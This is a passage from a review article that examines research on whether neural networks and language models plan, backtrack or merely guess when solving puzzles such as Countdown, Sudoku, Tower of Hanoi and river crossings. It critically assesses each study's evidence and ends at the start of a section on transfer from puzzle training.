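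There is some reason to think the solutions-only model found a new strategy. Its training examples showed how to choose between operations only by showing choices that had worked. With enough samples, it solved close to 70% of the test problems, while the program that generated its data had solved only 57% of the problems it tried.

Counting mistakes exaggerates the difference, though. A wrong first operation in a four-number problem leaves 48 ways to continue, and a depth-first search may have to go through all of them before it tries another first operation. A fresh sample starts from the beginning, so the same error wastes only one attempt. Some of the advantage therefore comes from restarting, and the researchers supplied both the restarts and the check on the answers. The network itself was better at picking operations that tend to lead to a given target.

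That is a real achievement, and the network is clearly not copying the program's search order. But nobody has extracted a written procedure from the network to compare with the 285,000 training solutions. Until someone does, it seems too strong to say that the network found a new strategy. The evidence fits the simpler description that it learned from examples to make better guesses.

Qin and colleagues used RL to continue training both Countdown models on the problems the models had already seen. The trace model had solved about half of the test problems and now solved nearly 70%, well above the program's 57%. Its mistakes also no longer closely matched the program's. Qin and colleagues concluded that the model had discovered new search strategies.

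RL improved the solutions-only model more narrowly, by making it reliable on problems it could already solve. After RL, it solved just over 40% of the problems on its first attempt, but its answers had become so similar that further samples added little. Before RL, it had found a correct answer to each of those problems within 64 samples.

The claim about the trace model lacks this kind of pass@k comparison. The paper compares one long trace before RL with one long trace after it, so the earlier model might have solved the same extra problems if it had been allowed several traces. After RL, the trace model was also only about as accurate as the solutions-only model had been before RL with parallel sampling. The trace model did stop imitating its teacher, but it remains unclear whether it then searched in a way that its earlier version never would have.

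### How many mistakes to demonstrate

Qin and colleagues compared solutions that included all of the dead ends with solutions that included none. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ordinary text on artificial solutions with a fixed number of backtracks, then applied RL. To make a solution with one backtrack, they inserted a wrong branch into a correct solution, then added a return to the last good step, from which the solution continued correctly.

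The experiments used Countdown with four to six numbers, Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells, and Arc-1D. In Arc-1D, the solver sees a few examples of how a row of coloured cells changes and must apply the same change to a new row. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after RL, with one answer allowed per problem.

| Task | Backtracks per demonstration | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2-3B |
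|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
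| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks per demonstration was zero on Arc-1D and one on Countdown for all three models. On Sudoku it was five for the Qwen models and ten for Llama. Cai and colleagues concluded that harder tasks need more backtracking. The Countdown result is the most convincing, since the differences are large and the best number was the same for all three models. It also held for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 35.2% of problems after training on demonstrations with no backtracks, 47.6% with one, 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three.

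The Sudoku result is less reliable. The smallest Qwen model solved 28.9% of puzzles when trained with five backtracks and none when trained with one or ten. Those zeros look more like failed training runs than evidence that five is the best number. Cai and colleagues describe training with the wrong number of backtracks as unstable. For Llama, the advantage of ten backtracks over five was less than two points. Three tasks are also too few to establish a rule about difficulty, especially since they differ in other ways. For example, the Arc-1D demonstrations applied transformation rules that the researchers had written by hand. RL without any demonstrations brought the smaller Qwen model to 23.4% on that task, so most of the increase to 90.1% probably came from being shown the rules.

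Cai and colleagues' Countdown figures favor backtracking, while Qin and colleagues found that a solutions-only model beat one that backtracked. The better method on the same game can depend on whether the experimenter fixes the number of answers or the amount of computation. Cai and colleagues scored a single answer, whatever its length. The smaller Qwen model's output averaged 109 tokens when its demonstrations contained no backtracks and 796 when they contained one. The model trained without backtracks could have written at least seven answers in the same number of tokens, and Qin and colleagues found that a solutions-only model makes good use of extra answers.

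Cai and colleagues also tried the method on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, with a model of half a billion parameters. No program can list every wrong turn in a mathematical argument, so they had a larger model rewrite the reference solutions, adding an error, pointing it out and then correcting it. Accuracy was 25.74% after training on the rewritten solutions and 20.78% after training on the originals. Cai and colleagues call this result preliminary. The larger model's wording and extra explanation may have helped as much as the added errors did. Cai and colleagues did not separate these effects by also training a model on solutions that the larger model had rewritten without an error.

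### A network that rewrites the whole board

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 27 million parameters with two parts, one of which updates its internal state several times for each update of the other. The network writes no steps, so a reader can't see it go back to an earlier step, as they can in a search trace. After every round of updates, the network can produce a complete grid. It then carries its internal state into another round, usually for up to 16 rounds. It can change any digit from one round to the next, which the network of Shah and colleagues could not do.

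Wang and colleagues also compiled a harder set of puzzles, Sudoku-Extreme, because they considered the usual collections too easy. They combined about 1.1 million easy puzzles with 3.1 million that included boards Sudoku players consider exceptionally difficult, and made sure that no test puzzle was a disguised version of a training puzzle. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a solver that uses logic to minimize guessing, had to backtrack. It backtracked an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles.

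*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that the network solved 55.0% of the test set after training on 1,000 of these puzzles and rearranged copies of them. Wang and colleagues trained it on 3.8 million puzzles to get the nearly perfect accuracy they advertise. An ordinary transformer of the same size, which makes only one pass over the board, failed completely with 1,000 puzzles and reached 16.9% with the full set.

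A small network can solve many puzzles on which a good program has to backtrack repeatedly. Wang and colleagues thought the grids it produced along the way resembled a depth-first search, with the network exploring a possibility and retreating from dead ends. They offered this as an impression and said that a definitive answer was beyond the scope of their work. Changing a digit isn't enough to count as backtracking, because a solver that fills the board at random and keeps altering digits that clash does that too, without ever returning to an earlier state.

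### One empty cell

Ren and Liu tested the network on almost finished boards. Sometimes it failed on a puzzle with a single empty cell. More often it found the answer to an easy puzzle in the first rounds and then replaced it with a wrong one in later rounds. It kept its answer on only about 75% of such puzzles.

The cause lies in a shortcut in the training. Adjusting a network that runs for many rounds normally means tracing each error back through all of them, which takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues traced it back only through the last updates. Their justification assumes that the network's internal state stops changing once it has found the answer. In symbols, if $\tilde{x}$ is the encoded puzzle and $\mathcal{F}$ is one round of updates, the final state $z^*$ should satisfy

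$$z^* = \mathcal{F}(z^*, \tilde{x}).$$

A fixed point is a state that further steps leave unchanged. The network reached one on the hard test puzzles it solved, but often didn't on easy puzzles, apparently because it had trained only on very hard boards and had little practice in leaving a nearly complete board unchanged. When Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

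Any program that works by deduction or backtracking can fill a single empty cell, because the row already contains the other eight digits. The original network's failure to do so shows that it had no general procedure of either kind, even though it could solve boards on which tdoku needs 22 backtracks. The failure is less striking because changing the training puzzles was enough to fix it, but the fix also shows that the network had not needed the more general skill to solve the hard boards.

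### Sudden jumps and false resting points

Ren and Liu found that the network's error on an individual puzzle typically drops a little at the start, stays level for many rounds, and then either suddenly falls to zero or never reaches it. Because these sudden drops happen at different times for different puzzles, the average error over many puzzles falls smoothly, which can look like steady improvement on each one.

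During the level stretch, the network is often caught near a false resting point, a state that it tends to return to although the corresponding grid is wrong. To find out what attracts it there, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in a grid $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1\bigr).$$

Here $u$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and $\mathrm{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times the digit $d$ appears in $u$. A row with three 7s adds 2 to the total, and a finished Sudoku scores 0. In the example Ren and Liu mapped, the false resting point had fewer conflicts than the states around it. On the way from there to the true solution, the number of conflicts rose slightly before dropping to zero. A process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at such a point. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that the network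 works this way.

They concluded that the network guesses rather than reasons, and tried to improve it by giving it more guesses. One method was to rename the digits, for instance by swapping the 3s and 7s, which leaves the puzzle logically the same. Another was to run ten versions of the network saved at different points in its training. In both cases, the final answer was the most common one among the runs that the network had marked as finished.

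| Method | Sudoku-Extreme solved |
|---|---|
| Original network | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Easier training puzzles only | 59.9% |
| Easier training puzzles and both kinds of extra guess | 96.9% |

More guesses alone therefore brought the network to 85.4%. The 96.9% also depended on the change in the training data.

The false resting points are stronger evidence against reasoning than the sudden jump or the benefit of renaming digits. One would expect a sudden jump from an ordinary backtracking program too, since its board may contain a wrong guess until shortly before the end. A program that always tries 1 before 2 and has to stop after a fixed number of steps would also solve some puzzles only when the digits have certain names. But a backtracking program backs up when it reaches a conflict, while this network can settle on a board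 full of conflicts and stay there. That makes a systematic search unlikely, though it doesn't show that the network is merely guessing, because a blind guess would almost never complete a hard Sudoku.

### A second look inside the same network

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examines the publicly released version of the network. It describes the network's method as "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which sounds much more like reasoning than Ren and Liu's term, guessing. But the two papers' measurements are more similar than these labels suggest.

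Repeating the computation mattered more than splitting the network into a slow and a fast part. A recurrent transformer with a single internal state, run for 16 rounds, solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions, and a version from slightly later in training solved only 25.4%. A transformer that made one pass solved at most 0.4%. The split is therefore probably not what allows the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to solve hard Sudokus.

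Rodrigues and Kang also altered the network's internal state while it ran. When they replaced the slower part's state with one from a different puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle, and accuracy per cell fell by 66.7 points when they did this in the last round. Moving a state from a late round into an early one, within the same puzzle, helped slightly. This is good evidence that the slower part carries a developing solution from round to round. These results are still compatible with sudden jumps, because they are averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu's averages were also smooth.

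The evidence that the network is "constraint-aware" is weaker. Small classifiers predicted from its internal state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions in the state that these classifiers relied on, the network did about as well as when they removed random ones. So the state contains information about conflicts, but the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses it in that form.

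The two studies differ somewhat on how the network fails. On solved puzzles, Rodrigues and Kang saw the internal state settle, with the change per round shrinking from about 3.0 to 0.09. On failed puzzles, it stayed scattered and kept oscillating. They present this as support for the false resting points, but continued oscillation fits better with another failure that Ren and Liu describe, in which the network wanders without settling. Both kinds probably occur, and we can't tell from an average over 107 failed puzzles how common each is.

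The network could achieve all of these results without backtracking. The figure of 22 backtracks per puzzle counts what tdoku does under its own rules, and a network that redraws the whole board up to 16 times can reach the same solution another way. To show that the network backtracks, a researcher would have to observe it choose a wrong digit, run into the consequences, and return to the earlier position to try the alternative.

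Written traces make backtracking easier to look for, but the words alone don't establish that it happened. Cai and colleagues shuffled their demonstrations so that each problem came with the solution to a different one, then applied RL as before. One of the resulting models reached a wrong number on a Countdown problem and wrote that it would go back to step 2. It did return to the earlier number and try another subtraction. It then wrote that the result matched the problem, but the formula it gave as its answer combined numbers from both attempts and matched neither.

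## Puzzle tests of general-purpose language models

The networks in the last section learned one kind of puzzle from data that researchers had made. Commercial language models have trained on many puzzles and solutions from the web. Experimenters can't control that training, but they can control the test, usually by enlarging a puzzle until the model fails and drawing conclusions from where and how it fails.

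Experiments of this kind started a public dispute in 2025. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The arguments about what such failures mean are much less dated.

### Four puzzles with a size setting

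In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long workings before they answer. A program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Roughly where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
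| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one prescribed stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n | 30 blocks |

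The main comparison was between models that write out their reasoning and close relatives that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were more accurate on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of its token allowance left.

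Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. Critics disputed the conclusion on several grounds, and Shojaee and colleagues addressed some of these objections in a revised version of the paper.

### Was there room for the answer?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared the same month. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) say in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that the reply began as a joke, but they consider some of its objections legitimate.

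One objection was that the answers to the larger Hanoi puzzles might not fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. An eight-disk answer takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen therefore suggested that models choose to stop early, and cited a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. An earlier draft of the reply had assumed that a model must rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have limited answers to six or seven disks.

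On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that merely stops early doesn't make a wrong move, so the typical failure wasn't a deliberately shortened list that a grader mistakenly counted as a failed attempt. The revised paper also drops all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and began each new request from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to have trouble at four disks, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer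 to a solution.

This rules out the length of a single answer as the main cause, but not accumulated error, because the model still had to get every move right across all the requests. Dividing the puzzle into short requests may even have made it harder, since a solver who sees only a position has to work out which disk to move next and can't simply continue the pattern of moves it has just written.

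### One slip in ten thousand tokens

If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and one wrong token ruins the answer, the chance that all $T$ tokens are right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T.$$

If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of writing a 10,000-token answer without an error is $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$, or 37%. At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

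For Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the chance of success. With ten tokens per move, the formula gives these results:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.99% per token | Success at 99.9% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically 0 |

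The right-hand column looks like a sudden collapse at around eight disks, although the imagined model stays the same as the puzzle grows. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks therefore can't show whether a model has reached the limit of its reasoning or has a small, constant chance of making a mistake on each move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and never corrected. Lawsen objected to the last assumption because models can detect their limits and adapt to them. If the imagined model corrected nine out of ten errors before its final answer, its effective accuracy would be 99.999% per token, and its chance of writing 10,000 correct tokens would rise from 37% to about 90%. But it would have to correct them in its working, because the checking program fails an answer at the first wrong move in the final list. According to Lawsen, models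 given a large Hanoi puzzle tend to write the list without any working.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence either. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move with 12 disks as with 10. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

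Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accidental slips by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token instead of sampling. The collapse remained, and it came slightly earlier on Hanoi, where the model solved no eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with sampling. So random sampling isn't the main cause, but this result doesn't address the arithmetic, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

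### Why a long answer need not involve planning

A person can solve the Tower of Hanoi without considering alternative moves. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the three pegs, and that direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. This rule works for a stack of any height, so even a solution of thousands of moves requires no looking ahead, and the difficulty lies in keeping track of the disks.

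A long Hanoi answer therefore tests execution, the ability to carry out a known procedure without error. Malek and colleagues found the same kind of decline in tasks that don't involve planning. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect at counting how often several words occurred in a 150-word paragraph. A longer text requires more counting but no deeper reasoning, yet o1's accuracy fell below 40% at 2,000 words.

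Shojaee and colleagues put a recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which they considered their most surprising result. The algorithm should have helped if the models had been failing because they couldn't find a method, so this is good evidence that they were failing for another reason. It's weaker evidence that they can't follow instructions, because the algorithm is a textbook example that the models had almost certainly learned already.

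To meet this objection, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a general backtracking search, not a procedure that determines each move. A model that follows it still has to do the whole search and write it out at length. A fairer test would have supplied a rule for choosing the next move.

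Lawsen instead removed the need to carry out the moves. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They succeeded in most cases, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials and called them preliminary. Even a perfect score would show little about planning, because the same short program solves 3 disks or 15, and many programming courses teach it. The models could write out the method as a program but couldn't reliably carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves.

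### The river that nobody could cross

The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also wrote that the models scored zero for correctly recognizing that the task was impossible, but he gave no examples of a model doing so.

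In the revised version, the researchers restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs and replied that the correction changes little. Most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule around the fourth crossing. This fairly answers the charge that the unsolvable cases produced the result. One of their transcripts suggests a more basic problem than planning. With only two pairs, the model sent both actors across and then misapplied the rule, reporting a violation although both agents were still on the other bank.

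The contrast with Hanoi puzzled the researchers, since the same model could make about 100 correct moves there. They noted that an 11-move river puzzle has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi puzzle, and suspected that the web contains few worked examples of larger river crossings. The scarcity of examples may well be part of the explanation. But the size of the search space matters only to a solver that searches, and one that knows the rule for Hanoi doesn't need to. River Crossing has no equally simple rule when the boat is small, and some trips have to bring back people who have already crossed. The model's failure is therefore what we would expect from either a lack of familiarity or a lack of planning.

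Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles, running each setting ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, so not every reasoning model of 2025 failed at three pairs. Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest settings were a three-person boat with four pairs and especially with five.

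The 100-pair puzzle is easy because the boat has four seats. One pair can stay with the boat and take the others over, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent, so the rule can't be broken. With three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat, and the solver has to split pairs up and reunite them in the right order. Difficulty peaks at five pairs because that is the largest number a three-seat boat can get across, which leaves very few sequences of crossings that work. Measuring planning by the number of moves would wrongly rank the 100-pair puzzle as harder than the five-pair one.

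### Corridors that test counting

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer example of a long task with no decisions in it. In the game of Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The full game is a demanding test of planning because the player can easily get a box permanently stuck. *SokoBench* removes nearly all of this difficulty. Its maps are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

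Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations, eight times each. An answer counted only if it contained exactly the right number of moves. Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and was close to zero in long corridors. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they saw no drop in effort on the harder puzzles. The models wrote more as the corridors grew longer, and often repeated the same thought until they ran out of tokens.

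The paper attributes this to the models losing count, though it presents the result as a limit on forward planning. A model with a small chance of miscounting each square will fail more often as the corridor grows, by the same arithmetic as before. A corridor offers no real choices, so its planning horizon is zero.

An experiment with planning software supports the counting explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini access to a classical planner, a program that finds the shortest solution to any problem stated in a formal language called PDDL. The model only had to translate the map into PDDL. DeepSeek R1 and models from Google and Anthropic were also tried, but they couldn't use the tools reliably. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model made just seven syntax errors in 320 runs, so the planner nearly always received a well-formed problem and solved it, but the model had often described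 a corridor that was too short. Vertical corridors, which spread the map over many lines of text, caused more errors than horizontal ones.

Since the planner doesn't make planning mistakes, these failures must come from reading the map. Monti and colleagues write that the results suggest inherent architectural limits, but this seems premature because the error depends on how the map is printed. They also acknowledge that corridors are mainly a sanity check and that success or failure on them may not carry over to richer tasks.

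### Sliding tiles without tools

The 8-puzzle comes closer to a real test of planning. Eight numbered tiles sit in a 3×3 frame with one gap, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. A tile already in place often has to move to let others through, so a player who only makes moves that bring immediate improvement gets stuck. The hardest positions need 31 moves. The player can undo every move, so no move makes the puzzle unsolvable, and it tests looking ahead rather than recovery from dead ends.

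In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random positions, using three kinds of prompt and not letting the models run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when the prompt included three worked examples of a simple search. Across all their first attempts, Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama solved none. The most common error for both Gemini and Llama was an illegal move, which suggests that they had lost track of the board.

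The researchers then let the models retry up to three times from the last legal position. They told each model what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest remaining solution had. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%. Its solutions took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. The hints made no clear difference for Gemini and GPT-5-mini, whose best rate was 18%. Both did at least as well when they continued from the last legal position without hints.

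Finally, to separate planning from keeping track of the board, the researchers showed the model the current board, the legal moves and its own previous move at each turn, and asked for one move. No model solved any puzzle within the 50-move limit. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit, making about six moves' worth of progress in about 47 legal moves.

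Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a failure of planning, since the setup removed the bookkeeping. But the setup also made it harder to stick to a plan. A model that writes a complete solution can follow one plan throughout, whereas here it had to start afresh every turn, without seeing its earlier reasoning or earlier boards. If it switches between two workable plans from one turn to the next, its moves can cancel out. That would explain why GPT-5-Thinking, which had solved up to 30% of the puzzles unaided, solved none with help. Forgetting doesn't fully account for the failure, since the prompt named the last move and told the model not to repeat positions. Letting the model keep its notes would show how much of the failure is due to planning.

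Schepanowski and Ling didn't let the models use code because it would hide the abilities they wanted to measure, which is reasonable for a study of what happens inside a model. But any of the larger models could probably have written a short search program that solves all 50 positions, so the results don't predict how well an agent with a computer would do.

### Puzzles that need an unfamiliar first step

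All of these puzzles have fixed, well-known rules, whereas *Sudoku-Bench* consists mostly of puzzles whose rules, or combinations of rules, are new to the solver. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) collected its 100 puzzles with the help of the hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about solving puzzles. Fifteen have a 4×4 grid, fifteen a 6×6 grid and seventy a 9×9 grid. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are difficult ordinary Sudokus, made by hand by the Japanese puzzle company Nikoli. The other puzzles are variants with extra rules, and many start with an empty grid. Before placing any digit, the solver has to notice something about how the rules interact, which puzzle fans call the break-in.

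One example, *Ascension*, adds two common rules to those of Sudoku. The digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base, and two cells a chess knight's move apart can't contain the same digit. In this layout, the knight rule forces the digit in each of several circles to reappear on the arrow of the next circle. Since a sum is larger than its parts, the digits in five circles must increase from one end of the grid to the other. The second circle is the sum of two digits, one of which is itself the sum of two digits, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger digits must follow it, so it is also at most 6. It is therefore 6, and the next three circles are 7, 8 and 9.

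An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in 35 minutes. None of the models Seely and colleagues tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon started guessing, which is hopeless on an empty 9×9 grid.

In May 2025, o3-mini had the best score for complete solutions in a single answer, at 14%. It solved 11 of the 4×4 puzzles, one 6×6 and two 9×9s. No other model solved any 9×9 puzzle. Sakana AI, the company that made the benchmark, described its hardest puzzles at the time as utterly out of reach of the strongest models. Companies have since replaced the tested models several times. For ordinary Sudokus, a newsletter called The Aggregate Digest reported in June 2026 that the best of 51 models scored 20% on a different test, Pencil Puzzle Bench, when it had to solve the puzzle in one go. That model was GPT-5.2, which dates from 2025,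 so even this list is a poor guide to the newest systems.

Finding a break-in is difficult in a different way from carrying out a long search. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports tdoku counts that reflect this difference, with 0.45 backtracks per puzzle for Sudoku-Bench and 22 for Sudoku-Extreme. Because tdoku handles only ordinary Sudokus, the lower figure presumably describes Sudoku-Bench's handmade Nikoli puzzles and not its variants. The Nikoli puzzles reward spotting the intended deduction and need very little trial and error. Testing the same model on these puzzles and on Sudoku-Extreme could show whether it is weak at search, at finding deductions, or at both. Adding the variants would show how well it handles rules it has to read first, which a network trained only on Sudoku grids cannot do.

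However, a correct grid doesn't prove that the model found the break-in. Seely and colleagues describe a 6×6 puzzle in which Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowed the possible sums along two lines to two combinations, then tried digits until one combination worked. This is a sensible method that combines some deduction with a small search. A computer program can search larger grids in the same way, and the researchers note that code easily solves many of the variants, including *Ascension*. The benchmark tests insight only as long as searching is impractical for the solver, so they excluded tools.

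Higher scores from later models will also need careful interpretation. Seely and colleagues released the benchmark with transcripts of experts explaining their solutions to thousands of puzzles, and the channel's videos are public. A model trained since then may have read the break-in for a particular puzzle, in which case it would not need to find a new strategy to solve it.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

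Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles from the web and made each one trivial with as few changes to the wording as possible. They use these "unpuzzles" to measure how much a model relies on puzzles it has seen.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, which changes all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they stay different, whereas a single colour would require all three to be 0. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

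OpenAI's o1 answered the unpuzzle correctly but used the method for the original puzzle. It calculated a remainder, found that the usual obstacle was gone, and concluded that a single colour must be possible, without mentioning the obvious pairs. Of o1's 97 solutions to unpuzzles, 38 contained material from the original puzzle, and 22 of these were wrong answers that repeated the original solution almost exactly.

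All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.8% of the originals right and 62.9% of the unpuzzles, and GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The smallest gap was o3's, from 87.6% to 74.2%. (The paper's text gives smaller gaps than its own table for some models.)

A model might also fail an unpuzzle because it is bad at trivial questions, for instance by treating them as trick questions. To check this, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a different story and the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans, and when fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to a third. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

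| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did better with the new story, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was causing errors. With 64 questions, o3's gain of five points is only about three answers, so the improvement across all nine models is stronger evidence than any single model's gain. Most models recovered only part of the loss. With the new story about football fans, o1 still scored 18 points lower than on the much harder original puzzles, which suggests that memory had also helped it on the originals.

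Familiarity can therefore raise a model's score on a famous puzzle and lower it on a near copy. The Tower of Hanoi is very well known, and the size experiments always used its standard version, so their results can't show how much of the models' success on small stacks came from working out the moves and how much from having seen them before. Testing the same models at the same sizes with one rule changed would help to separate the two.

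## Experiments that train on puzzles and test on other tasks

A model's puzzle score doesn't show how well it would do on other tasks. A transfer experiment measures this directly. Researchers test a model on an ordinary task, train it further on puzzles only, and repeat the test. If practice on puzzles builds a general skill, the second score should be higher.

Designers of training puzzles expect gains on other tasks because the reasoning habits practised on puzzles could carry over. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a suite of 400 puzzle generators, uses sorting a list as an example. A sorting program would do that job better, but the model is meant to practise the reasoning behind sorting. The paper argues that even working through a simple recursive function by hand can involve splitting a problem into parts, checking one's work and backtracking. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and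 colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty, covering algebra, logic, graph theory and games. Each comes with a program that checks the answers, so that RL can reward the correct ones. Enigmata and SynLogic, two other collections from 2025, supply puzzles for the same purpose.

### What else can raise a score

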